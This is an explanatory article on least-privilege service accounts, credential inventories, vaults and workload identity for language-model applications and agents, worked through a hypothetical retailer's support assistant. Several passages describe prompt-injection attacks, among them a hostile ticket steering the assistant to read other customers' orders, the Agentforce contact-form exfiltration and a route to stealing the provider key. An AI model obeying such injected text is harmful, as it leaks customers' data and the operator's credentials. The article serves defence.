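# Least-privilege service accounts and secret storage for applications and agents built on language models

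## What credentials an AI application holds and why they matter

An application built on a language model typically sends text to a model, usually on another company's servers, reads from databases, and calls other services to look up or change data. Each of these systems requires the application to prove its identity with a credential: a password, key, token or certificate. An attacker who takes over the application can use every credential it holds. Security engineers call everything the attacker can then read, change or spend the *blast radius* of that identity.

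The standard remedies, which predate language models, are to give each piece of software its own account with few permissions, keep secrets in a guarded store and replace them often. These remedies still work, but *agents* complicate them. An agent is a program that lets a model's output choose its next action, and that choice depends on text that strangers may have written.

### A support assistant and its demo copy

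A hypothetical retailer runs a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, looks up purchases in one database table called `orders`, sends both to one hosted model and returns the model's answer to the customer. A salesperson wants to show the assistant at a meeting, so a developer copies the code and the configuration file to a second server. The copy works immediately because the configuration file contains the credentials. Nobody deletes the copy after the meeting, so the retailer now has two *artifacts*, meaning separately deployed things, that share every credential.

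| Credential | What the assistant needs it for | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Sending prompts to the hosted model | Run model calls at the retailer's expense, exhaust its quota, and open any files the provider makes available to the same key |
| Cloud identity | Running on the retailer's cloud platform and fetching settings | Anything the platform permits that identity, which may include starting servers, reading other teams' data and fetching more secrets |
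| Database credential | Reading `orders` | Copy every customer's purchases, and alter or delete them if the credential permits writing |
| Ticket-system token | Reading tickets | Read all customer correspondence, and answer in the retailer's name if the token permits writing |

The entries in the right-hand column depend mostly on how much each credential permits and how long it lasts. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues note in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) that a broad token can authorise deletion, publication or movement into other systems, and that a long-lived one keeps working far from the agent that first held it.

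The forgotten demo doubles the number of places where a thief can look for credentials. Services that host demos are also targets. Kenney and colleagues recount that on 1 June 2024 the AI hosting company Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its service on which many people run demos, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret, but the users had to treat their keys as exposed.

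### How a system decides whether to answer

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines whether that caller is allowed to make it. When the assistant queries the order database, the database first checks that the caller is the assistant, then checks whether the assistant may read `orders`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

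Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the entity that receives permissions a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. For software, the principal is usually a *service account*, a named identity that belongs to the software instead of a person. The retailer might create one called `support-assistant`. If the demo runs under the same account, the database log shows the same name for both, so an investigator cannot tell which one copied the table.

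An identity and access management (IAM) system stores permissions as *IAM policies*, rules that state which identity may take which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. The assistant's policy could allow `support-assistant` to read rows from `orders` if the request comes from the production network. The system should refuse any request that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because somebody soon notices when a missing permission causes a refusal, while a missing prohibition lets the wrong request through and can stay hidden during normal use.

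Many credentials prove very little about the caller. A *bearer credential* works for anyone who holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the web standard for such tokens, defines the bearer as any party in possession of the token. An ordinary API key, which a model provider issues to a customer, works the same way. The provider's records show one key and one bill, whether the calls come from the assistant, the demo or a stranger's laptop.

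A signed identity token carries more information. The common format is the JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define as a compact set of claims, each a named piece of information about a subject. A signature protects the claims against alteration. The assistant's token for the order database might contain these four:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer-cloud",
  "sub": "support-assistant",
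  "aud": "orders-database",
  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the system that created the token, the subject (`sub`) is the identity the token describes, and the audience (`aud`) is the intended recipient. The expiry (`exp`) is the time from which recipients must reject the token, given in seconds since the start of 1970. In this example, it is 12:15 UTC on 5 December 2026, 15 minutes after the cloud platform issued the token.

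When the database receives the token, it verifies the signature with the issuer's key. This check fails if someone has changed `support-assistant` to `administrator`. The database also checks that it trusts the issuer, that the token's audience is the database's own name, and that the token hasn't expired, allowing at most a few minutes for differences between clocks. It then applies the policy for the token's subject. The standard requires a recipient to reject a token whose audience claim names a different recipient, so the ticket system must reject this one.

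Anyone who judges such a setup should check which claims the token actually contains, because all four are optional. A token without an audience or an expiry is still a well-formed JWT. Signing a token does not encrypt it, so anyone who holds a signed but unencrypted token can decode its contents. Most systems also treat a JWT as a bearer credential, so a thief who copies this one can read orders until 12:15 but cannot use it elsewhere, whereas a permanent database password has neither limit.

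The cloud platform can issue a token to a program without a stored password, because the platform started the program and has a record of the account it runs under. An identity that the platform proves this way is called a *workload identity*. Outside systems can accept these tokens and return their own short-lived access tokens, which is called *workload identity federation*.

Some credentials remain plain strings, which can be kept in a *vault*, a service that stores secrets encrypted, releases them only to authorised identities and records each release. The assistant presents its workload identity at start-up and receives the provider key. If the demo has its own identity, the vault will not release that key to it. Some vaults can also create a *dynamic secret*, such as a database login for one client that expires automatically after an hour. Once released, a key sits in the application's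 memory, where the vault cannot protect it. Using a vault also makes the cloud identity more valuable to an attacker, who could use it to request every secret that the vault would release to the assistant.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* is the classic answer to how much the assistant's policy should allow. Under this principle, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

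The support assistant needs permission only to read tickets, read one table, and call one model. The demo needs no access to customer data, because made-up tickets and a made-up order table would serve a sales audience just as well. It needs only its own provider key with a low spending limit.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents with a wider remit. Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, while an agent picks its tools as it goes, and that this flexibility tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put an open question to the industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict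 an agent's actions at deployment.

Even a program with modest permissions can use them to do harm on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

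The user never had the right to write to that file. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the staff who installed it, but could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Such a program is a *confused deputy*, meaning that someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority.

The compiler needed to write only the statistics file in that directory, so a narrower permission would have protected the billing records. The user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics by naming that file for the debugging output. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved the problem either, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to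 use it. The compiler would write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through one supplied by the user.

### When a ticket can steer the program

Like the compiler, the support assistant acts for two parties, the retailer whose service account it runs under and the customer whose ticket it answers. Suppose a ticket complains about a late parcel and ends with a paragraph, written like a company procedure, that tells the assistant to look up other customers' orders and include them in its answer. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If the model complies, the assistant queries `orders` with its own credential, and the database returns the rows because the credential is valid and permits the read.

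Prompt injection looks like an older problem, SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

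Surapani and colleagues find three differences between such an agent and Hardy's compiler. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, operators and services. The hostile request arrives inside ordinary content, such as a document or an email. The retailer's ticket system is therefore both a resource the assistant has permission to read and a channel through which any member of the public can send text to the model.

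Training makes models resist injected instructions more often. Surapani and colleagues value it as a first filter but not as the only control, because it makes unauthorised actions less frequent without ruling them out. Limits on the model's authority still apply when it follows an injected instruction. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under that rule, a model reading one customer's ticket could open only that customer's orders.

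*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the security firm Zenity demonstrated the attack on Agentforce, a widely sold Salesforce platform. Zenity planted instructions in a public contact form whose entries flow into a company's customer records. When an Agentforce agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, the instructions could steer it into querying account data, such as company names and deal sizes, and sending the results outside the company. The attacker didn't need a login, a stolen credential or a click by an employee. The attack could reach whatever data the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation included accounts, contacts and more.

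Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026 by repairing the filter on outgoing links, which closed one route for data to leave. The researchers warn that the same path exists wherever an agent reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. Recent reports support this warning. The Hacker News (2025) had reported an injection flaw in the same product, through the same kind of form, a year earlier. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These findings show that the attacks work, but not how often criminals use them.

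### Theft and misuse

The retailer therefore has to defend against two threats. The first is theft, in which an attacker copies a credential. Someone who copies the assistant's database password can connect from any machine the network allows and run any query the password permits, until the password expires or somebody changes it. The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping credentials in a vault, giving them short lifetimes and limiting which services accept them.

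In a *misuse*, the attacker steers the agent while the agent keeps its credential. Every request still comes from the usual server under the agent's own name, so the misuse is hard to spot in a log. Replacing the credential doesn't help, because the agent receives the new one too. The attacker can act only through the agent's tools, so the useful defences are fewer tools, narrower permissions and a check on each action by something other than the model.

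An account's permissions limit the damage it can be used to do, and better secret storage does not reduce those permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats out of 25 before and after moving credentials into a vault that never hands them to the agent. The score for discovery of a credential in the running program fell from 20 to 4, and prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, so their weak result for permissions is more believable. A token with write access keeps that access after it moves into a vault, so an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive action.

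Misuse can also lead to theft. If the assistant can read the file or setting that holds the provider key, an attacker can submit a ticket asking for the key. Kenney and colleagues describe this route as a five-stage chain that ends with the attacker using the key from somewhere else, no longer needing the assistant.

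## Finding shared accounts and working out what each one can reach

The retailer cannot narrow or revoke a credential that nobody remembers. Before giving the assistant and the demo separate accounts, it needs to know which credentials its software holds, which artifacts use each one, and what a thief could reach with it.

Attackers now search for forgotten credentials automatically. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026. An AI agent searched GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and signed in to Microsoft's cloud as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it was extracting data from a vault. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article.

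### Building the inventory

The systems that issue credentials are the best place to start, because each has a record of the ones it still accepts. The cloud platform, the model provider, the database and the ticket system can usually list their accounts and keys. A search of code and servers then finds the copies. Each credential gets one row in the inventory. This is the row for the database password that the assistant shares with the demo:

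| Entry | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A developer who has left | A current employee must take it over |
| Artifacts | Support assistant, sales demo | Two artifacts depend on one password |
| Environment | Production, demo server | A break-in at the demo server opens production data |
| Permissions | Read and write every table | The assistant needs to read only `orders` |
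| Expiry | None | A stolen copy works until somebody changes the password |
| Last use | Today, from two addresses | The demo is still connecting |
| How to revoke | Change the password, then update the assistant's settings | Both artifacts stop until they receive the new password |

An account's owner should be a person or team who can currently approve changes to it. Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, says companies should record the owner when they create an account, so they don't have to work out who is accountable during an incident. Google Cloud recommends putting the application's name in the account's address and a contact person in its description, where an investigator will see both.

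The permissions entry should describe what the credential can do, since a role's name rarely makes that clear. It should also list any other accounts the credential can act as.

A credential with an old "last use" date may be obsolete, or it may belong to a job that runs once a year. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to disable an unused service account before deleting it. Disabling is easy to undo, but if someone deletes an account and recreates it under the same name, the platform treats it as a new identity and the old permissions don't apply.

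Google Cloud customers can forbid the creation of new service account keys, but existing keys with no expiry date can keep working, and a company may not know it still has them. Stevens (2026), in *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data*, tested this in October 2026. With the block on, a request for a new key failed, but an older key still obtained a fresh access token. Stevens recommends exporting the list of keys with Google's Cloud Asset Inventory, picking out the user-managed keys that have no expiry, and checking when each last authenticated. Prompt checks matter because BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, keeps its log of which key read which table for 30 days by default, so a company that discovers a theft later may never learn what the thief copied.

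*Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026) lists eight questions to answer before replacing a credential. The table already covers most of them, but three are worth adding as columns: whether the credential has already leaked, where other copies exist, and how to restore service if the replacement breaks something.

An inventory of credentials reduces access only when somebody uses it to remove a permission, split an account or disable a key. Borah, who works for an agent security vendor, observes that permissions are just as broad after a company has listed its credentials as before. Borah thinks many companies stop there because discovery yields a number that grows every quarter and looks like progress.

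### Where forgotten credentials turn up

Source code is the obvious place to search for secrets, and private repositories contain them more often than public ones. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories that the company monitored in 2025, against 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers taking less care with code they expect no outsider to read. The search has to cover side branches and old versions, because deleting a key from the current file leaves it in the repository's history. Notebooks, in which data scientists mix code with its results, can hold a key in the code or in saved output.

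Build systems, which assemble and deploy software automatically, need credentials for whatever they deploy to. When malicious software packages known as Shai-Hulud 2 stole secrets from thousands of computers, GitGuardian analysed the secrets taken from 6,943 of them and found that 59% of those computers were build machines and the rest were personal workstations. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one settings file will usually leave copies elsewhere.

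The finished software can contain secrets too. GitGuardian scanned container images, which package an application with everything it needs to run, in registries that companies had left open to the internet. About 15% of the 23,000 secrets it found still worked. Searching code and images will miss secrets in chat and ticket systems, where people paste keys during urgent repairs. In 2025, 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded came only from such systems.

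Secrets also turn up in agents' configuration files. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, using a file that lists each tool and how to reach it. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides contribute to the problem because their examples put the key directly in the file.

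Demo projects leak credentials because developers build them quickly and often outside the company's repositories. GitGuardian describes developers and contractors who use real credentials for proof-of-concept work in personal repositories, where some become public.

A search for leaked keys can miss default service accounts, because nobody chose to create them and they may have no stored key. Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, creates one automatically. Unless company policy prevents it, the account receives the Editor role, which permits reading and changing all resources in the *project*, Google's container for related resources. A developer who starts a machine for a demo without naming an account may therefore give the demo that access. A Google Cloud setting stops the automatic grant but doesn't remove the role from existing accounts, so somebody has to find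 those accounts and remove the role by hand.

### How many AI credentials leak

In its latest annual count, published in March 2026, GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 of them were keys for one model provider, DeepSeek. Secrets for AI services made up about 4.5% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found in public GitHub commits, a total that grew by 34%.

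GitGuardian scans new commits (saved changes to code) with detectors that recognise the format of a particular service's keys, and uses machine learning to help classify passwords and other secrets that have no fixed format. If a detector is prone to false alarms, the company counts a secret only if it was valid when it first appeared. It counts every match for keys with a distinctive format, so the headline number includes keys that may never have worked or that their owners had already cancelled.

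The 81% may also overstate how much faster people are leaking AI keys. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and acknowledges that these now identify keys it might previously have classed as generic. Growth rates for single services are even less reliable. The report says leaked keys for Brave Search, a search service that many agents use, rose by 1,255%, while GitGuardian's blog summary says 135%. The company also sells products that address the problem, and a leaked key is not evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

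Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories, using a snapshot from August 2025. In July 2026 the company tried each candidate credential against the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days. Google Cloud service account credentials were the largest group, at 69,041. The snapshot contained only the main branch of each repository, so the scan missed secrets in old versions and side branches. The count covers all services, and Truffle Security did not give a separate total for AI.

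The two vendors agree that leaked credentials stay usable for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. *GitGuardian launches programme to warn on leaked credentials* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company traced 3,913 high-impact leaks to 1,532 organisations from spring 2026 onwards and warned them all, but only 35% responded.

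### How a shared account fails

Suppose the retailer now runs ten artifacts, including the assistant, a stock-forecasting job and several demos, under one organisation-wide service account called `ai-apps`.

The account accumulates permissions. When the forecasting job needs sales figures, an administrator grants `ai-apps` access to them, and the other nine artifacts get it too. Google Cloud warns that applications' needs diverge over time, so a shared account needs access to more and more resources. Removing access is harder than granting it. Google's tools can identify permissions that an account no longer uses, but a permission on `ai-apps` looks necessary as long as any of the ten artifacts uses it.

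As with the assistant and its demo, Google Cloud's audit logs name the service account but not the application behind it, so an investigator has to consider all ten applications, plus any employees who borrow the account for manual work. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes both reuse across applications and use by people in its list of the top risks from machine accounts, as summarised by The Hacker News (2025).

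Replacing a shared key can break everything that uses it, because all ten artifacts need the new key the moment the old one stops working. McDaniel notes that the account's documented owner may not know about the old script that still depends on it. Teams therefore leave the key alone, which helps explain why leaked credentials stay valid for so long. After a theft, the retailer would have to choose between leaving the thief connected and stopping all ten artifacts, including those the thief never touched.

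Access granted for a pilot also remains after the pilot ends. Borah illustrates this with a support agent whose developers gave it a token from an existing integration role for a two-week trial. The agent stayed in service and nobody narrowed the token, which could read the entire customer table although the agent needed only a single lookup. A prompt injection then made the agent disclose another customer's details. Borah argues that if the token had allowed only that lookup and expired when the trial ended, the same attack would have been just an anomaly in the log. On a shared account, removing a pilot's permissions is safe only after checking whether the other artifacts have come to rely on them.

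### Calculating the blast radius

A small calculation shows the benefit of separate accounts. Each of the ten artifacts needs three resources that no other artifact needs, such as a table, a mailbox or a storage folder. Attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given artifact in a year. The expected number of takeovers is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, however the retailer arranges its accounts.

If the artifacts share one account, each takeover exposes all 30 resources:

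10 × 0.02 × 30 = 6 resources a year

If each artifact has its own account, a takeover exposes three:

10 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.6 resources a year

Separate accounts limit the loss from a single takeover to three resources instead of 30, but they don't make a takeover less likely. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with either setup. The figure of 6 is slightly high because it counts a resource twice when attackers take over two artifacts in the same year. Counting each resource once gives about 5.5.

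Real artifacts often need some of the same things, which shrinks the gain. The shared account's reach depends on how many distinct resources the ten artifacts need between them:

| What each artifact needs | Distinct resources | Expected exposure, shared account | Expected exposure, separate accounts | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of its own | 30 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| One common to all, two of its own | 21 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 7 |
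| Two common to all, one of its own | 12 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| The same three as the others | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Counting resources also ignores differences in their value. Suppose all ten artifacts read the customer table, and losing it would do 100 times as much damage as losing any other resource. Replacing the shared account with separate ones would then reduce the expected loss in the second row by only 15%, from 0.2 × (100 + 20) = 24 units to 0.2 × (100 + 2) = 20.4. The retailer would gain more by limiting which rows and columns of that table each artifact can read.

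Permission to impersonate other accounts can cancel the gain. On many cloud platforms, one service account can be allowed to obtain tokens for another. If each of the ten accounts can impersonate all the others, taking over any one of them exposes 30 resources, and the expected exposure is back to 6.

Partial impersonation does more harm than it appears to because, as Google Cloud warns, an intruder can move from one account to the next, gaining permissions on the way. If the ten accounts form a chain in which each can impersonate only the next, the first reaches 30 resources, the second 27, and so on down to 3 for the last. These add up to 165, so the expected exposure is 0.02 × 165 = 3.3. If instead one account can impersonate the other nine and they can impersonate nobody, the expected exposure is 0.02 × (30 + 9 × 3) = 1.14, and more than half of that comes from the one powerful account.

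To find everything an account can reach, the retailer should list the accounts that account can impersonate, then the accounts those can impersonate, until no new names appear. The list should also include indirect routes. Google Cloud points out that anyone who can log in to a machine or change an automated build that runs under a service account may be able to use that account's permissions without the formal right to impersonate it.

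The calculation also assumes that attackers take over artifacts one at a time. If all ten run in one poorly isolated environment, or one build system stores all ten credentials, a single break-in can expose all 30 resources even when every artifact has its own account.

### The shared environment behind Google's chatbots

Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants, had this weakness until this year. *Rogue Agent*, a report from the security firm Varonis dated 7 July 2026, describes the flaw. Developers can add their own Python code to an agent's conversation flow in units called Code Blocks. Google ran this code on servers it managed, and all agents with Code Blocks in the same project shared one environment there.

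In that environment, a file called `code_execution_env.py` added each Code Block to some set-up code and executed the result. The file was writable, so an attacker could give an agent a Code Block that downloaded an altered version and overwrote the original. The attacker needed only one permission, `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, which an administrator could restrict to a single agent.

From then on, the altered file ran whenever any agent in the project executed a Code Block. It could read whole conversations, send them to an outside server and make a chatbot ask users to enter their passwords again. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so the agent's configuration looked normal. Google's logs did not record the replaced file or the injected code.

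The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affected only agents with Code Blocks, and that the realistic attacker was a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the problem in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it had "fully mitigated" the issue, knew of no customer compromise and required no action from customers.

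Varonis also knew of no attack before the fix, but it advises customers to review past playbook updates and check every Code Block. This is sensible because the logs would have shown the edit that started an attack but not what followed. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* found no separate security advisory from Google, so the technical account comes from Varonis.

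Separate service accounts would not have kept these agents apart, because the attack went through the environment where their code ran. The "environment" entry in an inventory should therefore list what each artifact shares with others at run time. Permission to edit an agent should count as permission to run code wherever the agent runs. An earlier Dialogflow flaw, which Google fixed in October 2025, involved a shared identity. Tenable, another security firm, found that some agent tools ran under a single Google-provided account with broad permissions. Anyone who could edit one of these tools could use it to call cloud functions they had no permission to call.

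### When sharing is acceptable

Sharing an account saves work, because each additional account needs an owner, a policy, regular reviews and somebody to retire it. Ten artifacts with separate test and production accounts would need 20 accounts. Sharing also gets a demo running sooner. Okta, which sells identity management, acknowledges in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) that when a team gives an agent a shared key, the agent calls the right services, the demos run cleanly and the project ships. Its objection is that the damage from one exposed key grows with every agent that uses it.

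A company can save some of that work without sharing accounts. Google Cloud lets an administrator grant a role to all service accounts in a project at once. If ten artifacts need the same access, the administrator can write one rule for all of them. Each artifact still appears under its own name in the logs, and the administrator can revoke its access without affecting the others. If their needs differ, the rule gives some artifacts more access than they need, as a shared account would.

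Sharing the account itself is reasonable for identical copies of one artifact, such as five servers that all run the production assistant. They need the same resources, as in the last row of the table, so separate accounts would not reduce what each server can reach. They also have the same owner, and the retailer deploys and retires them together. An investigator who needs to know which server acted can usually find out from the servers' own logs.

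Several short-lived demos can share an account too, if it reaches only made-up data, has a low spending limit and expires on a fixed date. Someone who stole its credentials could then use up the demo budget and read made-up orders. The demos should not share an account with anything in production, and an agent that reads text from the public should not share one with a job that has wider permissions. The retailer's sales demo could move to a shared demo account once somebody removes the production credentials that came with the copied configuration file.

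## Giving each application and agent its own identity

If the retailer creates a `support-demo` account and puts its password in the demo's configuration file, anyone who copies that file also gets the account's identity. The retailer can avoid this by having the platform that runs each program prove the program's identity. The configuration file then contains no secret, and a program that uses a copy of it on another server gets only the identity that server assigns, if any.

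### From attestation to access token

Before the platform issues a workload identity, it checks facts about the program, such as the machine it runs on and the account an administrator assigned to it. Engineers call this check *attestation*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In one of its drafts, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Identity Practices*, describe a sequence that many platforms share:

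1. The platform attests the *workload*, meaning the running program.
2. The platform issues a signed token that names the workload and the intended recipient.
3. The workload sends the token to a token service belonging to the system it wants to use.
4. The token service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and that one of its rules accepts the subject.
5. The token service returns its own short-lived access token.
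6. The workload presents the access token to the resource, such as the order database.

Resources on the same platform often accept the platform's token directly, without steps 3 to 5. For the exchange to work, an administrator must first configure which issuers the token service trusts and which subjects it accepts.

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend a separate token for each recipient. If one token names two recipients, either of them can present it to the other and impersonate the workload.

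### Where the first token comes from

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, starts them in groups called *pods*. Each pod runs under a service account, and a pod whose configuration names none gets a default one. A Kubernetes program on the machine requests a token for the pod and places it in a file that the pod can read, which makes it a *projected* token. The assistant's token might contain these claims:

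```
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.retailer.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:production:support-assistant",
  "aud": ["https://tokens.cloud.example"],
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472900,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "pod": { "name": "support-assistant-7c9f-x2k4" }
  }
}
```

The subject combines the account's name with its *namespace* (a named division of the cluster), which here is `production`. The audience is the cloud's token service, and the token expires 15 minutes after it is issued (`iat`). The last claim names the individual pod.

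The pod's configuration should set the token's audience and lifetime, because the defaults can be permissive. The sample Kubernetes token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho is valid for 31,536,000 seconds, or one year. Kubernetes can extend automatically mounted tokens to this length so that older programs, which read the token file only once, keep working. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, advises turning off the automatic token for any pod that doesn't call the Kubernetes API, especially one in which an agent runs code it has generated.

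Virtual machines in the large clouds get their tokens from a *metadata server* at a local address, commonly 169.254.169.254. When a program requests a token, the platform identifies the machine and returns a token for the service account attached to it. If the platform checks only the machine's identity, any process on it can get a token for that account.

An outsider may also be able to obtain the credential by making the application request it. If the support assistant could open web links, an outsider could submit a ticket containing a link to the metadata address. Some platforms require a special header that a plain link cannot add. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho also want applications to prevent untrusted input from triggering such requests, including through redirects.

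SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification that gives workloads the same form of name wherever they run, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The assistant's name might be `spiffe://retailer.example/production/support-assistant`. A SPIRE process on each machine provides a local interface through which programs can request their identity without presenting a credential. SPIRE itself looks up facts about the caller, such as the user it runs under and its Kubernetes labels, and compares them with entries that an administrator has registered.

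If they match, the program receives either a signed JWT or an X.509 certificate. The certificate ties the program's name to a private key, and the program proves that it holds this key whenever it connects, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it. The JWT is a bearer credential, which anyone who copies it can use, but it can be very short-lived. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's example lasts five minutes.

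SPIFFE is most useful to a company that runs software on several platforms. A company that runs SPIRE has to guard SPIRE's signing keys, because anyone who obtains them can create any identity in the company's SPIFFE domain.

### How finely to divide identities

The retailer can assign identities at several levels:

| One identity per | Containment | Attribution | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
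| Artifact | A takeover exposes one artifact's resources | Logs name the artifact | One owner and one policy per artifact |
| Artifact and environment | A break-in at the demo or test copy does not open production data | Logs separate production from test | About twice as many accounts with two environments |
| Agent instance (one running copy or conversation) | No better unless instances have different permissions | Logs name the instance, and the retailer can cut it off alone | Software must create and delete identities automatically |
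| Task (such as one ticket) | The identity can reach only what that task needs | Logs connect each query to a ticket | A trusted component must work out permissions for every task |

A per-task identity could restrict the assistant to the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. But at 2,000 tickets a day, the retailer would need software to create an identity for each ticket and give it the right permissions. The assistant's model must not choose those permissions, because a hostile ticket could influence the choice.

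In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's open-source platform of the same name, which starts a separate pod for each conversation and gives it a new X.509 identity. By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes the identity after five idle minutes. It keeps the conversation's files for the next pod, so a hostile instruction saved in them can outlast the identity the agent used to save it. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of other platforms but don't measure how well it withstands attacks.

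Specialists disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether its details should be fixed or change with each task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. The credentials that prove this identity expire and are renewed.

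The Kubernetes token has the same subject for every copy of the assistant, so one policy covers them all, and its pod claim identifies the copy that made a request. This helps an investigator only if the receiving service records the pod claim or the retailer can match the service's log with the cluster's.

Most companies can sensibly start with one identity for each application or agent in each environment. An agent's identity is worth dividing further if the agent reads text from strangers or its tasks need very different permissions.

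### The assistant and its demo

Suppose the retailer moves its support assistant and the demo to Kubernetes. It creates a service account called `support-assistant` in the `production` namespace and another called `support-demo` in the `demo` namespace. The cloud's token service exchanges the assistant's token for an access token that can read `orders`, and exchanges the demo's token for one that can read only the made-up order table.

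If a salesperson now asks for another demo, a developer can copy the code and the configuration file, but the copy won't reach customer data because it runs in `demo` under the demo's account, which the order database rejects. The developer may find this inconvenient, since the old copy worked immediately, so the retailer should have a demo account and made-up data ready.

This separation depends on who can create pods in `production`. Anyone who can do so can create one that uses the `support-assistant` account, and Kubernetes will give that pod a valid token for the account. The retailer should therefore treat permission to create pods in a namespace as permission to use every service account there.

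Some systems won't accept these tokens. An older ticket system, for example, may still require a fixed key, which belongs in the vault. Some model providers accept federated tokens, but others issue only keys.

### Mistakes that undo the separation

An administrator who expects more support tools might configure the token service to accept any subject matching `system:serviceaccount:*:support-*`. This pattern also matches `system:serviceaccount:demo:support-demo`, so the demo could obtain the production assistant's access. Requiring exact subjects avoids this problem but means adding a new rule for each tool.

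A loose rule is more dangerous when strangers use the same issuer. GitHub signs tokens for its customers' automated builds under a shared issuer address. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* therefore recommends a condition such as this one:

```
assertion.repository_owner=='ORGANIZATION' &&
assertion.ref=='refs/heads/main'
```

The first line accepts only builds from the company's own repositories. Without it, tokens from other GitHub customers could pass the issuer check, and only the permissions granted afterwards would keep them out. The second line excludes builds from other branches, where code may not have gone through review. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, doesn't need a condition like the first because each customer organisation has its own issuer address.

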